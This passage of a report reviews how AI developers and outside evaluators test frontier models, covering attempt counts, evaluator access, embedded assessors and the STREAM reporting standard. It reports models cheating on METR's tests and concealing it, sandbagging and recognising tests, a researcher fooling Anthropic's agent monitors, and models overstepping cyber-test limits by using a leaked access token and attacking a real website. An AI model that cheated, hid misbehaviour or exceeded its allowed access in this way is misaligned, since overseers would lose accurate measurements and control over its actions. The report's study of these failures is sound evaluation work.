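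Outsiders clearly influenced the correction, since Google credited METR's method. But METR's role was to design the test, and a company that notices it has scored a public test in a non-standard way has reason to fix the mistake even if nobody complains. Stein-Perlman's post cannot have prompted the correction, because it describes it as already made.

### What the cards state about attempts and uncertainty

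Developers were already publishing some attempt counts before these disputes, mostly for hacking exercises.

| Document | Attempts or runs | Uncertainty or budget |
|---|---|---|
| o1 card, December 2024 | 12 at each capture-the-flag exercise | Up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, February 2025 | 30 at most hacking challenges, 5 at simulated networks, 20 at hard coding problems | Margins on the biology trial, middle half of runs on RE-Bench |
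| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 | 1 on general benchmarks unless marked, 50 on situational awareness, none stated for hacking | None stated for hacking |
| Gemini 2.5 technical report, 2025 | 5 to 50 at hacking challenges, 16 or 43 runs per RE-Bench score | 95% intervals and 32 hours per task on RE-Bench |

The clearest improvement is from Google's model card to its later technical report. In the report, Google added a paragraph headed "Elicitation" to the cybersecurity results. It described a simple harness in which the model could run commands and Python scripts, and explained that one success in 10 to 50 attempts counted as solving a challenge. This closely matches the complaint from that spring that the card barely mentioned elicitation. But Google had already promised in the card to publish a more detailed technical report once the models were generally available, so it may have planned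 to add this detail before anyone complained.

Some of the progress that Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro over Gemini 2.0 on its "key skills" set of hacking challenges may have come from extra attempts. Google disclosed in a caption that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts and the other models 10 to 30. If a model has a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 26% chance of solving it in ten attempts and a 78% chance in fifty.

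Developers need to explain what their error margins measure. In Anthropic's biology trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. They scored 24% ± 9% without the model and 50% ± 21% with it. Anthropic calculated an uplift of about 2.1 times, below the upper limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. If the ± gives the uncertainty in the average, the true average with the model could be as high as 71%, which would put the uplift at about 3.0, over the limit. If it instead describes how much individual participants differed, the average is more certain and the result is more reassuring.

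Reporting improved unevenly from card to card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully succeeded in two of the three simulated networks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic gave no such count for Claude Opus 4, reporting only that performance on all three was "generally higher".

Developers can be exact about the number of attempts when they present a model's strengths. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* specifies that its result for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used one attempt, while its other results from the same mathematics site were the best of 32.

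### When a success is not a real success

Counting the best of many attempts makes cheating a bigger problem, because one false success is enough to mark a task as solved. A model that cheats successfully and undetected on one attempt in ten will falsely pass 65% of tasks if it gets ten attempts at each. Anthropic reviewed some transcripts of the hacking tests for cheating and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had once located the hidden text by searching the file system instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Google checked how the best run on each RE-Bench task had earned its score and reported no obvious cheating.

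By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make one model's score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

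METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 40% if they discard them and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so how testers treat the cheating runs determines whether this task lies above or below it.

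The effect was so large for Sol partly because METR has few very long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those runs avoids both errors only if the model would have done about as well on them without cheating as it did on the others, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks that are hardest for it.

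More attempts would have narrowed the ranges in the table but would not have resolved the differences between the estimates. The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest because of how METR classified the runs. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and most of the uncertainty was statistical.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the standard figure of 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. METR said that neither this figure nor the other two were robust measurements, and that the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold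 for AI self-improvement.

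## Access for outside evaluators

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but METR could still judge the model, partly because OpenAI had given METR other benchmark scores. An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims only as far as the developer allows. Readers who see an evaluator named in a system card therefore learn little unless they also know what access and information the developer provided.

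### What access consists of

Access has several parts, and each helps to prevent a different mistake.

| What the evaluator gets | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Enough time before release | Taking a hurried first result for the model's limit |
| The checkpoint that the developer will release | Judging a different model |
| A helpful-only version, with filters off | Counting refusals as inability |
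| The model's written-out reasoning | Missing cheating or deliberate failure |
| Facts about training and the developer's own results | Trusting evidence that training has distorted |
| Freedom to publish | Leaving the public with only the findings the developer likes |
| A developer's check of the draft for secrets and factual errors | Leaking trade secrets or publishing errors |

Evaluators need time because they often revise their first conclusions. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about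 half the time.

Published access times can exaggerate how much testing took place. miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that an evaluator given a model seven days before launch did not necessarily have seven days to evaluate it.

A model's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, can show why it failed. If a model gives a wrong answer to a question about growing a virus, for example, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or recognised a test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reasoning may show which, unless the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Evaluators can't reliably detect such training from the reasoning, so they have to ask the developer.

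A developer that reviews an outside evaluator's report before publication may catch factual mistakes, but if its approval is required, it can also hold back an unwelcome conclusion.

### Three proposed levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sorted these kinds of access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wanted to make the European Union's code of practice more specific, because it calls for "appropriate" access without explaining in detail what that means.

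| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning and the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities behind each answer | A full view of the model's internal workings, and the ability to change them |
| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
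| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The probabilities in Level 2 are useful when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model writes one particular harmful command in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the command once. An evaluator that can see the probability of each token can multiply those probabilities along the command and calculate the 0.1% directly. (This works only for wording that the evaluator thought of in advance, so it helps less with long tasks that a model can complete in many ways.)

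Level 3 access lets evaluators look for abilities that the model does not show in its answers. For example, they can alter the model's internal activity and see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite several studies of open models in which such methods found harmful behaviour that questions alone had missed. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

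Developers have reasons to limit access. Outsiders can work out some details of a model's design from its token probabilities, and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could control most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of everything an auditor opens. They consider Level 2 access clearly feasible.

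A longer testing period makes it more likely that evaluators will test an outdated version of the model. A developer could reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early checkpoint first and the final model later, as long as they had time to repeat the most important tests.

Even Level 1, the lowest of the three, requires more time than many evaluators had received. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had 15 days with OpenAI's o3.

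### What METR received from OpenAI

METR tested many OpenAI models between 2024 and 2026, so its reports show how one evaluator's access changed. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had the same difficulty with o1 that December, when OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint and METR did not know how the model had learned to call its tools.

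In August 2025, METR asked OpenAI for information about GPT-5 that more testing could not have supplied. Its "assurance checklist" contained questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR therefore had some evidence that GPT-5 was not hiding much capability, whereas for o1-preview it had been able to report what the model did but not how much more it might do.

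The checklist is good evidence that an outsider changed what a developer disclosed to evaluators, because METR asked the questions and OpenAI answered them. Outside readers learned less. Sato, who works at METR, explained in an online comment that the public report left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not examine the exact assurances METR had relied on.

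A developer can also give a wrong answer in good faith. METR asked Anthropic for similar assurances when it reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks in October 2025, and followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. Its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic might not have noticed them if METR had used a written checklist without interviews.

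By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR much more access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with its safeguards removed), the model's raw reasoning, updated answers to questions about risk, and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. The guide addresses the problem METR had with o1's tools, and the final checkpoint addresses the complaint that outsiders had tested a different model from the one on sale.

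Even with better access, METR could not get a usable measurement because Sol cheated so often. But METR learned about incidents inside OpenAI and saw some of the model's misbehaviour for itself, including attempts to conceal it. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches such obvious misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an evaluator can't rule this out by testing a finished model shortly before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

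METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's evaluation reports up to the one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The list has no report on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. METR may have covered that model in a wider risk assessment that ran from August to October.

### Testing companies instead of models

METR had already tried a broader approach that spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

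It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's attempts to stop it. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) credits the depth of access with allowing a statement about risk that did not need the caveats of earlier projects.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in its written reasoning, which the researcher's notes stood in for. METR judged that monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Someone testing a model from outside the company could not have learned either of these things.

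The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project before approving the use of its private information, and readers would never have known that it had taken part. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

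METR was unusually frank about how its need for companies' cooperation affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices may have been necessary to get four competitors into one project, but they also mean that readers cannot use the report to rank the companies or fill gaps in any one company's system cards.

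### Payment, secrecy and the right to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) sets out the company's terms for outside testers and describes three kinds of work. Independent evaluators run their own tests, methodology reviewers check OpenAI's tests, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for example, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

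By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators models that it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. For GPT-5, groups that tested cybersecurity and biology had versions with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read the model's reasoning directly.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has reason to be agreeable. Refusing payment doesn't entirely remove that problem either. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, but it relies on developers for access and computing, and says this influenced what it published.

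OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. According to contract extracts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version it has not released to the public by the time the assessor wants to publish.

Consider an evaluator that tests a helpful-only version of a model before launch. OpenAI then releases the ordinary version with safeguards. Because the helpful-only version never goes on sale, the evaluator appears to need OpenAI's permission to publish what it found even after the launch. The same applies to an early checkpoint. Under these terms, the access most useful for finding dangerous abilities leaves an evaluator least free to report them. (A second extract ends most secrecy obligations after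 two years, though not for trade secrets.)

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the extracts, because the contract terms themselves count as confidential and an evaluator could not simply have disclosed them.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only weeks earlier, METR had published the four-company report without needing approval. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it had changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

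### What government testers received

Government institutes can bring expertise in national security that many private evaluators lack, but they too depend on developers' cooperation. In their joint test of o1 in December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment. (The American institute later became CAISI.)

OpenAI gave the UK institute much deeper access from May 2025, when the institute began testing its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided:

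- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- helpful-only versions of models;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations;
- the option to switch off particular safeguards during testing.

Switching off some safeguards lets testers measure the others. Suppose a harmful request must pass three independent filters, each of which stops 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three, so a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably see none succeed and won't learn which filter is strong. With two filters off, about ten of those attempts will get past the third, and the tester can study how.

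OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, so the institute's testers could keep working after doing things that would have got an ordinary user banned. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers tried again after OpenAI fixed problems. OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

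This is some of the best evidence that outside testing improved a product, although it comes from OpenAI's own account. It is weaker evidence about elicitation, because the institute was trying to break safeguards. A company can provide excellent access for that work while giving evaluators little chance to learn how dangerous the model is without safeguards. OpenAI also had its own reasons to arrange the tests, since it needed working safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

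### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's system cards show that even a well-known evaluator's test can be very short. Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo worried that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A reader who saw only the low rates would therefore have found them more reassuring than Apollo did. More time might not have resolved Apollo's concern, but it would have allowed Apollo to try less recognisable tests.

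Anthropic was more open with METR by then. METR reviewed several company documents, including Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, and its researcher had access to Anthropic's internal systems the following spring. Such access does not automatically improve the tests in a particular system card, because an evaluator may learn a lot about how a company monitors its own agents and still have too few days to test whether the next model can help with weapons.

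METR's list suggests that Google worked with outside evaluators differently. The list includes twelve model evaluations done in partnership with developers, all of models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. METR tested Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in 2025, but the list has no separate report on it. In 2026, Google took part in METR's four-company assessment, which covered Google's most capable internal model at the time. This gave METR deeper access than many evaluators get before a launch, but its conclusions applied to the companies as a group and do not replace a published test of Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon.

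### The accidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, two outside evaluators lost control of cyber tests with reduced safeguards while using OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August.

The UK institute set up simulated networks for models to attack. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

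The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one, Sol registered accounts with outside services and used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. In the other, Sol made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

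The second accident happened at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities. Irregular meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the system. The made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real site, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise, and then found and used login details for it.

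These accidents call for different remedies. Irregular needed to check that its test was offline. The UK institute had chosen a realistic test, so it needed clearer instructions and closer monitoring. It began the evaluation on 25 July, identified the unusual activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. A rule requiring prompt notification would have shortened that six-day delay without weakening the test.

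In a post, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how to identify risky evaluations, when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, how to isolate and monitor tests, and when to stop them. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of independent testing, and it announced no specific new limits in the post. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations.

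A halt prevents accidents in outsiders' systems but also removes an independent check while developers continue to build stronger models. Testing with reduced safeguards continued after the accidents. In September, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off.

### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, promised to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) linked Amodei's essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and warned of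 catastrophic risks. Evaluators had wanted more access for years, but accidents and public alarm seem to explain why both companies promised it that month.

Later that month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This is much looser than a promise of employee-like access, and a company could meet it with a narrow audit.

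Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Accenture therefore did not meet the standard that a group of evaluators had called for in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

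According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams by mid-October. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It could demand narrow redactions, and METR could dispute them in public without revealing the redacted information.

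Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic announced the terms, METR published a proposal for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. The proposal came too late to have produced the deal by itself, but METR had probably been making similar requests in the talks. Outside pressure therefore explains the publication terms better than it explains the original pledge.

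Anthropic planned three tiers of outside evaluators with different terms, and those in the lowest tier needed its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

In November, METR published a report on a separate project that had begun before the pledge. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward because the company's chief executive was calling for a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said METR had reached its conclusions completely independently, but that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the missing details were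 commercially sensitive and might help others speed up too.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over three employees, whom the company fired in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

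OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Apollo would look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
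| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and restricted contact with employees |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

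The restriction on contact drew the most criticism. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

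Interviews with employees are especially useful for investigating under-elicitation. Test records show what a team tried, but an engineer may remember a better scaffold that the team never had time to test. The engineers who know about these untried methods may not be on the list of employees evaluators are allowed to interview.

OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak with other employees, that the industry had no standards for embedded assessments, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. These are fair points about a pilot, but they do not make the access employee-like, since employees can normally talk to colleagues without asking the company first.

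Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House agreement and did not mention the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's reference to that agreement. The published terms support Mowshowitz's reading.

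In some respects, though, OpenAI offered more access than evaluators had received before. Goodfire's researchers would study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which falls under the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues had described ten months earlier. Goodfire's findings would be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to technical help than to an independent check.

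OpenAI agreed to let METR examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and alerts from monitoring systems. METR would choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Five months earlier, in June, METR had written that testing a finished model could not show whether training was teaching models to hide their misbehaviour. The access closely matches that criticism, which suggests that METR influenced what the assessment would cover, even though the Hugging Face attack and the White House agreement gave OpenAI other reasons to admit outsiders.

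## How much the cards disclose and explain

Most readers never see what an outside evaluator finds inside a company, so they still judge a model by the developer's own card. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that developers published test scores, many of them high, and then declared the model safe without explaining how the scores led to that verdict or what score would have changed it.

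### Strong scores and an unexplained verdict

His clearest example was biology in OpenAI's o3 card. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. It matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model below High, its threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, though it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing it.

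OpenAI may have been right. Answering questions about a virus experiment is easier than guiding a beginner through one, and a model could beat experts on written questions and still be little help over weeks of laboratory work. But when a test is easier than the real task, failing it is good evidence that a model can't do the task, while passing it doesn't show whether the model can. Once o3 had passed, OpenAI needed other evidence that the model fell short of High, and it didn't explain in the card what that evidence was.

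A commenter under the post defended a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, arguing that real work requires long memory and learning on the job, while current tests require neither. The commenter also agreed that Anthropic should explain its verdicts better. These views are consistent, because a developer that thinks expert-level scores are compatible with safety has more to explain than one whose model scored badly.

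Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic dropped an explanation between two cards. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic called its version of the LAB-Bench biology test saturated and no longer considered it valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the test but did not mention its earlier judgement. Someone who read only the newer card would have found the result reassuring.

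He separated this complaint from the one about elicitation because it would be much easier to fix. Better elicitation takes staff and computing power, whereas a developer that has reached a verdict presumably already knows why. He was unsure when asked, in effect, why any of this mattered, and he did not expect test results to influence companies' decisions much.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints of this kind into a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin was independent, and the other seven authors came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and thanked both Stein-Perlman and Steven Adler for feedback. The standard grew out of a checklist that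 co-author Luca Righetti had made in 2024 for analysing such reports, so it wasn't simply a reply to the June post.

STREAM has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | Items | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test informs, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how people or a model graded the answers |
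| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, the techniques used to draw out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Suitable statistics, the uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human participants did and under what conditions, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, the time staff had to consider the results, disagreements |

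McCaslin and colleagues give each item one point, half a point or nothing. A developer gets half a point for supplying all of the minimum they set for that item, and a full point for also supplying all or most of a longer list.

To meet the minimum on elicitation techniques, a developer must describe how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers (for example, by keeping the best of five), which tools they gave it and what scaffold they used. For the full point, it must also give the limits on time or tokens, settings such as temperature, how it designed the prompts and, if it fine-tuned the model, what data it used. A developer that leaves out how the answers were sampled should get nothing for the item, even if it describes its prompts, tools and scaffold at length.

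The item on versions covers whether the tested model was identical to the released one. A developer that tested only other versions has to estimate how much their abilities differed from the released model's. OpenAI hadn't done this when it first published the o1 card.

One item in the last group closely matches Stein-Perlman's request. A developer earns half a point for stating what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion, and the full point for also stating whether it had registered those conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible outside body. Without conditions registered beforehand, a company can see a model's high score and then decide that it isn't worrying.

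The standard covers only the reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it completely, which would give readers enough information to see that the test was bad. McCaslin and colleagues also left out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts, which often influence a verdict more than question sets do.

They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable item. To the objection that staff have no time for this before a launch, they answer that many items take only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template.

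### Three cards against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used the STREAM standard to grade the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped write the standard. To limit the effect of any one person's judgement, two of them graded most tests separately before the group agreed on a mark. They also sent each company its results before publication so that its safety team could object.

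The cards all predate STREAM. Low marks therefore don't mean that anyone ignored it, but they do give a baseline for judging later cards.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for a test of laboratory protocols in the o3 card, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result on any one test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. If a developer had copied the best practice found anywhere in the three cards, it would have at least partly met 16 of 23 items and fully met eight. (The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

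No test in any card scored points on the other seven items, which included a detailed description of elicitation, an example question and the conditions that would have overturned the verdict.

A card could score zero for elicitation and still disclose something about it. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that many reports give some basic information, and their marks could not show some differences between cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported testing helpful-only models, while Google DeepMind had not mentioned one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three had reported task-specific fine-tuning.

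The marks also depend on what a grader looks for, because a card can cover many tests but give readers too little detail about each one to check it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the same month, rated Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting for Claude 4 as highly detailed, partly because it covered more than ten evaluations. But even Anthropic's best-documented test missed more than half of STREAM's items.

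Reed and colleagues gave three examples of how a missing detail can affect a reader's understanding of the results. In one, Google had charted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests beside those of older Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, and the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the rest. Their chart is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, most readers would see the risk differently if they knew that the model was about as good as an expert, and not only that it was somewhat better than the last Gemini.

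The second example was the same virology test in the o3 card. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The card's results therefore showed no improvement in virology from o1 to o3, while the harder format showed a clear one. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published the recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI concealed nothing. But the format OpenAI used may have been too easy to show a difference between the models, and readers had no way to tell whether it was.

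Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

Reed and colleagues warned against generalising from three cards published within a few months. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Later cards

No later system card is known to cite STREAM, so there is no direct evidence that a developer adopted it. All three companies knew about the standard, since their safety teams had received their marks. A developer could also follow some of the items without naming the standard. In May 2026, OpenAI advised outside evaluators to report many of the same elicitation details, although this advice doesn't bind the company's own cards.

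Broader surveys suggest that voluntary standards of this kind have had little effect. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared STREAM with more than a dozen other formats and tools and concluded that most reporting formats "remain proposals on paper". They also checked about 102,000 published test results by computer and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider supplied the basic details 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

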